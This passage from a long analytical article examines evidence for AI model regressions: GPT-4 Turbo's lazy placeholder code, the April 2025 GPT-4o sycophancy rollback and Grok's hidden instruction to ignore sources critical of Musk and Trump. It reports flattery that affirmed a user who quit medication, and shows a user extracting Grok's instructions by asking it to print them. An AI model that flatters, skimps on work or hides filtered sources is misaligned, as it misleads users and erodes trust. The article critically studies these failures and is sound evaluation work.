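The best public numbers come from aider, a tool that programmers use to edit code with a language model. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a benchmark that the tool's developer built to provoke lazy coding. In each of the 89 tasks, the model must move a method out of a large Python class and into a separate function. A program then checks that the new function contains about as much code as the old method, so a model fails if it writes a placeholder comment instead of the code.

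The November model passed 20% of the tasks, compared with 26% for the June version of GPT-4. With 89 tasks, that difference is only about one standard error. The June model was also at a disadvantage, because 28% of the files were too long for it to read. Among the roughly 64 files that did fit, the June model passed about 36%. The November model passed at most 28% of those files, which assumes that all its successes were among them. This makes a real decline somewhat more likely, but the gap is still only about one standard error.

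The scores also include failures other than laziness. The November model failed about 71 tasks but wrote lazy comments in only 12, and aider gives no count of tasks with lazy comments for the June model.

On the same benchmark, the November model, GPT-4 Turbo, tripled its score to 61% when aider asked for the edits as a unified diff, a common format that lists the lines to remove and add. The number of tasks with lazy comments fell from 12 to 4. The June model's score rose to 59%. So GPT-4 Turbo could write much of the missing code, which agrees with Mollick's impression and suggests that a good part of the problem was behavior rather than capability. Scores fell when the prompt used some of the folk remedies users were sharing, claiming that the user was blind, had no hands and would tip $2,000.

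The January model did not clearly fix the problem on this benchmark. In *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, aider reports that it beat the November model in the old edit format but did worse with unified diffs, and concludes that it "seems lazier" overall. The next release, in April, scored 34% in aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024), published two months after Altman's post. Aider called it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model by a significant margin. If the April model was also tested with unified diffs, as that ranking implies, its drop from the November model's 61% is nearly four standard errors, which is far too large to be due to chance.

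On aider's other benchmark, a set of 133 mostly short exercises, the April model scored 62% and the earlier GPT-4 models between 63% and 66%. Someone who tested only short problems would have seen almost no change, consistent with OpenAI's December warning that only some prompts might be affected. In April, aider still used the November model, which had started the complaints, as its default and rated it "by far the strongest coder of the GPT-4 models".

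OpenAI never published a cause, though in December it had made the general point that training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in style and in how often they refuse. The Decoder mentions a hypothesis that OpenAI had distilled GPT-4 Turbo, meaning trained it to imitate a larger model, to reduce costs. Louise Matsakis observed in Semafor that a lazier chatbot saves OpenAI money, which would be a motive for shortening answers, but nobody produced evidence that OpenAI had done so on purpose.

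The size of the regression in ChatGPT is also unknown. aider tested models through the API, on tasks chosen because they made GPT-4 Turbo lazy, so its scores don't show how often ordinary users got worse answers. Testing later models doesn't help either. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o wrote about 326 words when asked for 1,000, and 988 when pressed for detail, but this doesn't show whether an earlier version would have written more. Measuring the 2023 change would have required giving ChatGPT the same requests in October and again in December, and nobody published such a comparison.

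## How much a report that the model got worse proves

In late 2023, complaints were almost the only evidence that ChatGPT had become worse at finishing its work, and OpenAI's next release partly confirmed them. But people have complained about nearly every popular model. Judging what such complaints prove requires knowing how opinions shift when a model stays the same. Evidence on this was scarce until Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied more than a million votes on unchanged models. (Their lead author is not the Chen of the 2023 drift study.)

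### The same models, judged for 15 months

The votes come from Chatbot Arena, a public website that LMSYS ran at the time. A visitor types a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. She can vote for either answer, call a tie, or choose "both are bad", and the site shows the models' names only after she votes. Under its later name, LMArena, the site describes the last option as being for answers that "aren't up to your standards".

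Chen, Zheng and Zhu took the site's log from May 1, 2023 to August 14, 2024 and kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models were fixed versions, leaving out votes that involved any of 23 aliases. The fixed versions were 33 dated snapshots, such as `gpt-4-0314`, and 73 open models with published weights.

They describe each vote with a simple threshold model. A voter perceives the two answers as having quality $q_a$ and $q_b$, and she has a minimum standard, $r$. She votes "both are bad" if

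$$\max(q_a, q_b) < r$$

and otherwise prefers the better answer. Suppose she would give two answers 6 and 5 out of 10 and accepts anything that scores at least 5. She votes for the first. If her minimum rises to 7, she rejects both, although she still thinks the first is better.

For a fixed pair of models, "both are bad" votes can become more common because voters raise their minimum standard or because they notice more flaws in the same answers. The paper calls voters "pickier" in either case, since the votes would look the same. The answers may also get worse because the prompts are harder or because someone has changed how the models are run.

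The analysis compared each pair only with itself over time. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and averaged 17.1% over the period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that received at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The standard error understates the uncertainty in this rate. About 92% of the votes date from 2024, and the typical vote was on a pair that stayed on the site for only about two months, so the trend combines many short, overlapping stretches. Separate estimates for each month show a rise of 17.8 points from May 2023 to August 2024, which is closer to 1.2 points a month. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month. A rise of one to two points a month is a reasonable summary.

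When voters chose a winner, they picked the stronger model about two thirds of the time, and in 2024 this share showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13). The share would have fallen toward one half if voters had become careless, or if the stronger models had deteriorated while their opponents stayed the same. In 2023, it dropped by as much as 9 points in the early months before leveling off, but those months had few votes. An average over all pairs can also hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

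The rise also appeared within individual voters' records. Among voters seen over at least a month, it was 1.90 points a month. In comparisons of the same voter's verdicts on the same pair at least a month apart, it was 2.30, though with a much larger standard error of 0.68. Newcomers were also harsher the later they arrived, with their first recorded vote on a given pair 1.25 points more likely to be "both are bad" for each later month. They may have learned higher standards from using AI elsewhere, or later arrivals may have been a different kind of person.

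The study identifies voters by network address. People in one office can share an address, and one person can have several, so some of the changes it attributes to individual voters may be differences between people. This matters for understanding how a person's judgment changes, but less for judging complaints that a model got worse, because an unchanged model gets worse verdicts whether existing voters become harsher or new voters are harsher to begin with.

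### Were the answers really the same?

People might have started asking harder questions. The log labels each prompt's language, difficulty and content, and adjusting for these and for the length of the conversation lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month. For easy English prompts with a single reply, it was 1.30. The log doesn't include the text of the prompts, so it can't be used to compare verdicts on identical questions. Among prompts that LMSYS had flagged as recurring often, the rise was 1.61 points, but the standard error of 0.96 is too large to rule out no change.

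Someone could also have changed the software around a fixed model. A change in answer length could be a sign of this, and only 8 of the 40 models checked passed the test for stable length. Answers from Llama 3 70B, an open model with fixed weights, grew about 6% longer each month, while those from the Claude 3 Opus snapshot grew about 3% shorter. These figures are adjusted for the length and language of the prompts, so something else about the prompts or the serving was probably changing. Among pairs of models with stable lengths, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.16 points a month, about two thirds of the main estimate. Part of the main estimate may therefore have nothing to do with voters' standards, but most of it remains among these pairs.

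Changes to the website don't seem to explain the rise either. Programmers edited the code of the voting page 56 times during the study, and between edits the trend was still 1.03 points a month.

The paper's preferred explanation is that people adjust their standards to the best AI they know. An average model on the site in August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against an average model from May 2023. Yet across all votes, including those on new models, voters chose "both are bad" about as often at the end (20.6%) as at the start (19.4%). This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because model quality rose almost in a straight line and the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over the same months. If standards do follow quality, they adjust slowly, since seeing a strong model in one round didn't make voters harsher in the next.

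The data end in August 2024, and standards may have risen faster or slower since. Newer votes from the site aren't directly comparable. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* explains that the site's new interface lets people continue after a vote and gives the winning answer to the next two models as context, and that this contributed to changes in scores.

### From blind votes to complaints

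Arena votes are also only a stand-in for complaints elsewhere. Arena voters compare two anonymous answers and don't report whether a model got worse, whereas people who complain on Reddit compare a named product with their memory of it, often after reading other people's opinions.

*Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) offers the closest comparison on Reddit. It collected 668,063 posts from October 2022 to December 2025 and used a language model to classify the attitude of posts that mentioned a single AI system. The share of negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%, or about half a point a month. Google's share also rose, but Anthropic's fell from 49% to 27% in about two years. These products changed constantly, so the figures don't measure users' standards alone. Anthropic's result shows that complaints don't always increase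 over time, and that a company can improve its product, or its reputation, faster than its users' standards rise.

### The likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine this background level of dissatisfaction with a new set of complaints:

$$\frac{P(\text{change} \mid \text{reports})}{P(\text{no change} \mid \text{reports})} = \frac{P(\text{change})}{P(\text{no change})} \times \frac{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{change})}{P(\text{reports} \mid \text{no change})}$$

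The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, measures how many times more likely this pattern of reports is if something changed than if nothing did. If the ratio is 1, the reports are not evidence either way, however many there are.

Suppose that in any week there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that Quill, the imaginary assistant from the start, changes in a way users could notice. The other numbers in this table are also invented, but they show how much the pattern matters.

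| What happens in one week | Probability if Quill changed | Probability if it didn't | Likelihood ratio | Resulting chance of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone posts that Quill "got dumber" | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 12% |
| Twice the usual number of such posts | 40% | 10% | 4 | 31% |
| Ten strangers report that letters stop mid-sentence | 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 92% |

The third pattern would be rare even after a real change, since most changes don't cut letters short. It is still strong evidence, because it would be much rarer if the model hadn't changed.

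Real changes to a model often don't lead to complaints. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared attitudes before and after 35 model releases and found a statistically significant shift in only 17. Some of the other releases had too few posts to tell, but attitudes hardly changed after several that were widely discussed. A week with few complaints on Reddit is therefore only weak evidence that a model stayed the same.

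The Arena results help estimate the other half of the ratio, the probability that dissatisfaction would grow without a change. Suppose Quill's makers ask users to rate its answers, and the share of bad ratings rises from 17% to 22% over three months. This rise doesn't show that the model changed, because a drift of 1.71 points a month would add 5.1 points in that time. If a fault had added another 5 points, the share should have reached about 27%, so a rise of only 5 points is slight evidence against a fault of that size.

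If the same rise happened in one day, drift couldn't explain it, because the trend adds less than 0.06 points a day. Chance is also unlikely to explain it. With 2,000 ratings a day, the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 points, so the rise is more than four standard errors. Taken at face value, this gives a likelihood ratio in the thousands.

But Arena's unchanged models had two sudden jumps of about this size or larger. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 5.0 points when GPT-4o arrived on the site in May 2024, and by 8.7 points on August 7, when traffic rose sharply from about 5,800 votes a day to 7,500. Neither jump has a known cause. Two jumps in 68 weeks is a rate of about 3% a week. If a serious fault in Quill would produce such a jump half the time, the likelihood ratio is about 17, which raises the chance of a change from 10% to 65%. This is good reason to investigate,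 but it is far from the near certainty the standard error suggested.

Comparing the model with others that haven't changed would help show whether it got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu analyzed 18 models with many votes separately and found a significant rise in "both are bad" votes for 17 of them. Anyone tracking these models one at a time would have concluded that those 17 had deteriorated. For each model, they then estimated the general monthly shift from pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that shift. This reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. If Quill's bad ratings jump by 5 points on the same day as those of several fixed models, the likely cause is a change in the raters or the survey.

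### What makes a report stronger or weaker

A report that a model got worse deserves more weight if users can say when the decline happened than if they felt it over several months, because rising standards would also make a model seem gradually worse. A date also lets others check release notes or their own records for a change at that time.

Specific symptoms make a report stronger evidence for a similar reason. Almost any bad experience fits the description "it got dumber", but many of the programmers who complained in November 2023 had found the same kind of placeholder comment. Real changes can also produce complaints with no shared symptom. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that users of the coding tool described very different problems that spring because three unrelated changes had reached different groups at different times.

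Additional reports strengthen the evidence only to the extent that they are independent. Suppose each report alone has a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten independent reports of the same change have a combined ratio of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, but if nine of them just repeat the first, the combined ratio is still 2. Reports on social media usually fall somewhere between these two cases, and it's hard to tell where, because people who read a complaint may start looking for the same fault in their own conversations.

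People who expect a model to be worse may also rate the same answers lower. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) had 173 people choose between two chatbots that both ran on GPT-4o mini. One was labeled with five stars for performance and a poor energy rating, the other with three stars and a good energy rating. The 68 people who chose the three-star chatbot were less satisfied with it than the others were with theirs (a median of 5.33 against 6.00) and rated its quality lower. They chose it themselves, so they may have differed from the others to begin with, but the result is what one would expect if a label can lower people's opinion of a chatbot.

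Expectations seem to affect how people judge their performance more reliably than they affect the performance itself. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), telling people that a system was adaptive changed how well they thought they had done but had no significant effect on their error rate. Performance can change too, though not always in the expected direction. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) found that people worked faster and better with a fake AI system even after hearing that it would perform poorly. A rumor that Quill has declined could therefore easily make its letters seem worse, but it can't change which clauses a saved letter contains.

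Saved outputs let people compare a model's behavior over time without relying on memory, as long as they have several answers to the same request from each date. Records that people kept before they suspected a change are especially useful, because nobody chose them to prove a point. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026) mentions an audit of 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions, which could show what the tool had done, not just how users felt about it.

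An outsider can also make a small version of the frozen-model comparison. Each month, she sends a new set of requests to both the service she thinks may have changed and an open model on her own computer, whose weights can't change unless she replaces them. She then asks someone to rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. If ratings of both fall, the rater has probably become harsher or the requests harder. If only the service's ratings fall, a change in the service is the more likely explanation.

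In ordinary use, people's requests often get harder over time, which can make an unchanged model seem worse. A tenant who began by asking Quill for letters may now ask it to interpret court decisions, and a programmer's project grows every month, so the same model has more to keep track of. Adjusting for prompts made little difference on Arena, but about 86% of the votes there followed a single exchange, so that result is little evidence about someone who has worked with one assistant on one project for half a year.

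A report backed by weak evidence can still be right. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) admits that the first complaints about real faults in Claude were "difficult to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback". Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. A provider's failure to find a fault is therefore limited evidence too, especially if its tests don't resemble what people were doing when they complained. The provider's first explanation may also be incomplete. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's executives initially attributed the Claude Code complaints to changes listed in its public changelog, and later acknowledged three engineering mistakes.

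### The Gemini poll of autumn 2026

A poll on the technology site Android Authority had most of these weaknesses. Walker (2026) asked readers, "Do you feel that Google Gemini has gotten worse in recent months?" in *Wait, is Google Gemini really getting 'dumber'?* on October 14, 2026. He reported the results on November 3 in *Google has a growing Gemini problem that readers find hard to ignore* (2026). Of more than 1,200 votes, over 60% were yes, just under 20% were no, 14.6% were unsure, and 5.6% were from readers who didn't use Gemini. Excluding those non-users, nearly 65% voted yes.

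A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of only about three points. But readers chose whether to vote, and people with a grievance have more reason to click on an article about whether Gemini is getting dumber. Before they reached the question, they had also read Walker's description of Gemini as a "horrendous" phone assistant and several Reddit complaints about its models. The poll also had no option for saying that Gemini had improved.

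The word "Gemini" was also ambiguous, because it is the name of Google's models, its chatbot and the assistant that replaced Google Assistant on phones and in cars. A reader whose car assistant got an address wrong and a reader whose code stopped working could both vote yes.

Five days before the poll opened, Google also made a change that it announced. *Survey shows Google's recent Gemini downgrade isn't going down well* (Walker, 2026) reports that from October 9, free users lost access to newer Gemini models and subscribers to the cheapest paid plan lost the Pro models. Gemini had become worse for those users, even if Google hadn't altered any model. One Reddit user blamed a different update, which had introduced low, medium and high thinking levels. *Google má problém*, on the Czech site Centrum.cz, adds that Gemini can choose a model automatically and that paying users who reach certain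 limits may continue on the lighter Flash-Lite. The poll results don't distinguish any of these causes from a silent change to a model.

One commenter estimated that the answers he got had become less comprehensive "by a factor of about five" and concluded that Google was using less computing power. If he had saved some old answers, others could have repeated his requests to check whether the answers had changed. His explanation would still be a guess, since a new system prompt or a lower thinking level could also shorten answers.

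The poll's likelihood ratio for a silent decline is probably close to 1. A majority of yes votes would be likely if Google had quietly made Gemini worse, but also if it had only restricted access, or if readers had become harder to please and the unhappy ones had voted. Without a baseline, we can't tell how much more likely that result would be if Gemini had got worse. Android Authority could have supplied one by asking the same readers the same question about ChatGPT and Claude. It could also have asked everyone who voted yes for an old conversation to rerun.

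## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

The complaints about GPT-4o in April 2025 were much better evidence than the Gemini poll. Many users reported the same problem within a few days and posted ChatGPT's replies for others to judge. OpenAI soon agreed that something was wrong, withdrew the update and explained how a flattering model had passed its checks.

### From rollout to rollback

By OpenAI's account, the rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished on Friday. That Friday, Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality", which Neowin (2025) reported along with the news that OpenAI was sharing no new benchmarks. The same day, a user told him that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately". Altman's answer, preserved by PC Gamer (2025), was "yeah it glazes too much", followed by a promise to fix it. (Glazing is slang for excessive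 praise.)

The word "lately" in this exchange suggests that the user had noticed the flattery before the April update. *ChatGPT's Flattery Problem* (Crouse, 2025) reported three days before Altman's reply that users had been complaining about flattery since OpenAI's previous update on March 27. The user may have been describing the March version, the April version or both, so the exchange does not establish that the April update was detected within a day.

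OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and had concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Altman wrote that day, in a post quoted by Fortune, that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made its personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, taking about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Altman said on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would probably follow later that day. Most people therefore had the new version for about four days, not the 48 hours that PC Gamer gives.

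### What the screenshots could prove

Many of the examples were funny. On Reddit, someone showed ChatGPT what he said was a new draft of a school paper. The reply, as quoted in The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025), begins "Bro. This is incredible." When another user proposed selling "shit on a stick" as a gag gift, ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000, according to VentureBeat (2025). Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* includes an April 27 post in which ChatGPT praised a user who claimed to have saved a toaster at the expense of three cows and two cats.

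Other examples were more worrying. On April 28, an account that often criticizes AI posted a test in which it played someone who had stopped taking medication, left his family and believed they were sending radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of him for speaking his truth. A Reddit user described a similar response to a decision to stop taking medication, but OpenAI declined to comment on that case, according to Gerken's *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*.

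Josh Whiton, a user, tested ChatGPT by asking it to estimate his IQ in deliberately misspelled, ungrammatical English. It put him "easily in the 130–145 range" (VentureBeat, 2025). His result is better evidence of flattery than praise for a school paper, because anyone can see that the question gave no grounds for the answer.

None of these posts shows how often ChatGPT flattered people. It had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if only one in a million had received an absurd compliment, there would have been 500 examples to share. People naturally posted the most extreme ones. Their saved memories or custom instructions may also have influenced the replies. Nobody could tell from a screenshot whether the update was responsible without seeing the March version's answers to the same questions.

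A repeated test would have helped. By April 30, after the rollback, the developer Tim Duffy had created one called syco-bench, which measures sycophancy in different models. Testing through the API might have missed the change. Neowin reported on Friday, the day of the release, that developers couldn't yet use the new version through the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) said the next day that the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest` still pointed to the newest ChatGPT model. If Neowin was right, someone monitoring that alias on Friday would have seen no change while ChatGPT's users were already getting different answers.

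### How useful changes added up to flattery

OpenAI attributes the problem to post-training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including attempts to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

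Suppose Quill's makers score each answer out of 10 on a main signal, *m*, and on user approval, *u*, and give approval a share *w* of the total reward:

$$R = (1-w)\,m + w\,u$$

A tenant asks whether she has a good case against her landlord. A frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on approval, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. The engineers try two changes, each of which gives 20% of the weight to approval. With either change alone, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. With both, approval has 40% of the weight and the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. Training would then make flattery more likely, even though both changes had passed when the engineers tested them separately.

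These numbers are invented, because OpenAI hasn't published its signals or their weights. Its two posts about the episode also don't report an experiment in which it removed one change at a time, so it's unknown how much each change contributed. In the shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on April 29, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later one, it added that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

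Some early coverage attributed the problem to the system prompt instead. On April 28, VentureBeat quoted Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the company had launched the update "with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's full account four days later mentions no faulty prompt at launch. OpenAI also went on to replace the model, which fits a training fault better. If the prompt had been the whole problem, restoring the old one on Sunday night would have been enough.

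While the rollback was under way, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin suggested that prompting can't simply switch off sycophancy once fine-tuning has put it in a model's weights, according to The Decoder. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behavior, made a similar point to Reddit users, calling system prompts too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully.

### The checks before release

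The most detailed outside account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One of these, which employees called HH, stood out in A/B tests and became the April update.

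| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates |
| A/B test | A small number of users' ratings, preferences and usage patterns | Users preferred HH and were more likely to come back daily |
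| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model felt to experienced model designers who talked to it | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |

The safety evaluations mostly covered users trying to get something harmful out of the model, so they were unlikely to reveal that it would flatter someone who shared a bad business plan. OpenAI also tested for some kinds of misbehavior by the model itself, such as deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch.

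OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test is harder to excuse. Its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process.

Accounts of the vibe checks conflict. OpenAI writes that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which handled ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI might not count a Slack channel as formally flagging a problem, and it acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk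 for some time. But if the employees are right, the testers had identified the fault much more precisely than OpenAI's description suggests.

OpenAI's managers had to choose between a favorable A/B test and the subjective objections of a few expert testers. They launched the update because users had liked it. OpenAI later said this was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a problem its other measurements missed.

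### Why the A/B test pointed the wrong way

A bigger A/B test probably wouldn't have revealed the flattery problem. Suppose that better science answers alone would lead users to prefer the new version 51% of the time, and that flattery raises this to 55%. With more users, OpenAI could measure the 55% more precisely and become more confident that it should launch, but it still couldn't tell that most of the advantage came from flattery.

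The A/B test also shared a weakness with the training. OpenAI had just added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which trained the model partly to win approval, and the test used the same ratings as one of its measures.

Users may also enjoy a compliment at first but stop valuing it once they notice that every idea gets one. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A participant in an A/B test also sees only her own conversations, so if ChatGPT calls her plan exceptional, she might reasonably believe it. After the launch, Reddit posts showing that ChatGPT had praised "shit on a stick" just as highly could give her reason to doubt the compliment.

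An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. In a later sample of conversations, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. In a test with 100,000 participants, that would be about 70 people. If all 70 went from satisfied to dissatisfied, the satisfaction rate would fall by only 0.07 percentage points. Some of them might give a higher rating to a chatbot that confirmed their delusions.

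Transformer's *The dangers of sycophancy* observed with concern that many users seemed to enjoy the flattery, and Jang said that some had found the outgoing style useful for brainstorming. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, argued that shaping a model's personality with A/B tests inevitably produces sycophancy. That goes too far. OpenAI had no separate test for flattery, but a company that has one can run A/B tests and still refuse to launch a model that fails it.

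### The version that came back

The restored model was the March version, known inside OpenAI as GG. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", but it had already drawn complaints, and Altman's remark about the "last couple of" updates included it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

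OpenAI had warnings about ChatGPT's behavior in March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Reporters later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and wrote that it had acted as a yes-man for some users throughout the spring and summer. The April update lasted only days, so it can't explain that whole period, and the cases don't show how much harm the update added.

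Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o flattered so clumsily, and that more skillful flattery would be harder to notice. The March version gives his argument some support. Its flattery was obvious enough to annoy people on Reddit, but OpenAI withdrew only the April version, which was much cruder.

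### What OpenAI promised, and whether it did it

On May 2, OpenAI promised to announce its updates to ChatGPT's models, "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, require formal approval of each new model's behavior, and block a launch over problems with personality or reliability even if the A/B test results looked good. In some cases, volunteers would try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch.

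When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in March, Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes consisted of a single tweet. OpenAI's website now has a longer entry for that date.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* up to August 2026 show some improvement. On May 12, 2025, the company announced even a subtle change to GPT-4o's system instructions, which only made the model more likely to call the image generator when a user wanted a picture. In October, it described training GPT-5 Instant to recognize distress better. During 2026, it announced several changes of tone, including a "more measured and grounded" GPT-5.2 Instant in February and a GPT-5.5 Instant with fewer bullet-heavy answers in May. These descriptions are specific enough for users to check against their own conversations.

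The first lapse came about a month after the promise. OpenAI deployed a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, to improve the length of its answers, but the notes have no entry for the deployment. Less than a week later, on June 6, 2025, OpenAI said it was rolling back the snapshot because its automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. In *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user wrote that this might be why the service had kept flagging his request to rewrite some text, in a conversation he had already given up on.

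The second was the January 2026 cut to ChatGPT's thinking time, which OpenAI didn't disclose until February 4, along with another small reduction made the day before. In the entry, OpenAI says it adjusts these defaults periodically as it experiments with the balance between quality and speed. Users who noticed worse answers in mid-January would have found no explanation in the notes for more than three weeks, even though the promise had covered this kind of small change.

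OpenAI has also only occasionally listed known limitations. A good example is its June 2025 note on ChatGPT's voice mode, where it warned of lower audio quality and rare sounds resembling advertisements or background music. None of its 2026 notes on tone mentions a weakness in the model's new style.

OpenAI also began giving more notice before retiring models, though it hadn't promised to. In August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. Willison (2025) called the removal a big surprise in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, even though the release notes mentioned it. GPT-4o later returned, and OpenAI gave two weeks' notice before retiring it again in February 2026 and 90 days' notice for o3.

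Outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's promise to block launches over behavior, because they never see a blocked model. OpenAI also still had the incentive that led it to overrule its testers. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

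The release notes are also a poor way to find broken promises. OpenAI disclosed the o4-mini deployment when it withdrew the snapshot, and the January cuts when it repaired one that was accidental. If it made other unannounced changes and never had to reverse them, the notes would not mention them.

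## Grok's three instruction changes in 2025

Three times in 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, suddenly behaved differently and xAI blamed its instructions. In May, after the second incident, xAI began publishing those instructions, going further than OpenAI, which promised fuller notes on its updates that month. Grok is available through a private chat app and as a bot on Musk's social network X, where users can tag @grok under a post and everyone can read the reply.

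### February: sources to ignore

xAI released Grok 3 on February 17. The next weekend, users asked it who spread the most misinformation, with its "Think" setting turned on so that they could see the model's reasoning before its answer. According to TechCrunch (2025), the reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Musk or Donald Trump, and the site's own reporter got the same result once. Jackson (2025), in *Grok AI Blocks Responses Claiming Trump and Musk “Spread Misinformation”*, describes a user who simply asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when it looked for sources on that question. The key line, in a February 23 post that Latin Times (2025) reproduces, was "Ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation."

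Users might not have discovered this from the answers alone. In an archived conversation that Euronews (2025) describes, Grok wrote that it didn't have enough data to name the biggest spreader, but called Musk "a notable contender" because of his reach. Users could mistake that answer for ordinary caution, since they can't see which sources a chatbot has left out.

Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed the instruction the same day. He blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and said this person had come from OpenAI and hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture, according to Fortune (2025). He said xAI had reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. In another post, preserved by Windows Central (2025), he wrote that xAI deliberately leaves its prompts unprotected so that users can see them.

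Outsiders could check much of this story. They had seen the instruction in two ways, xAI confirmed it, and reporters found that Grok soon named Trump and Musk again. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports Babuschkin's statement that Musk wasn't involved, but the public has only Babuschkin's word for that and for what he said about the employee. It's also unclear when the instruction first appeared, though Grok 3 was less than a week old, so its users noticed within days at most.

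Removing the line may not have brought the old answers back. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports tests from April in which Grok no longer described Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as fine-tuning. When someone asked for more openness about those, Babuschkin replied "Good point". A more innocent explanation is that Grok searches the web and X, so newly published material can change its answers. The April prompt contained no suspicious line, and outsiders never determined why the answers had changed.

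### May 14: one topic under every post

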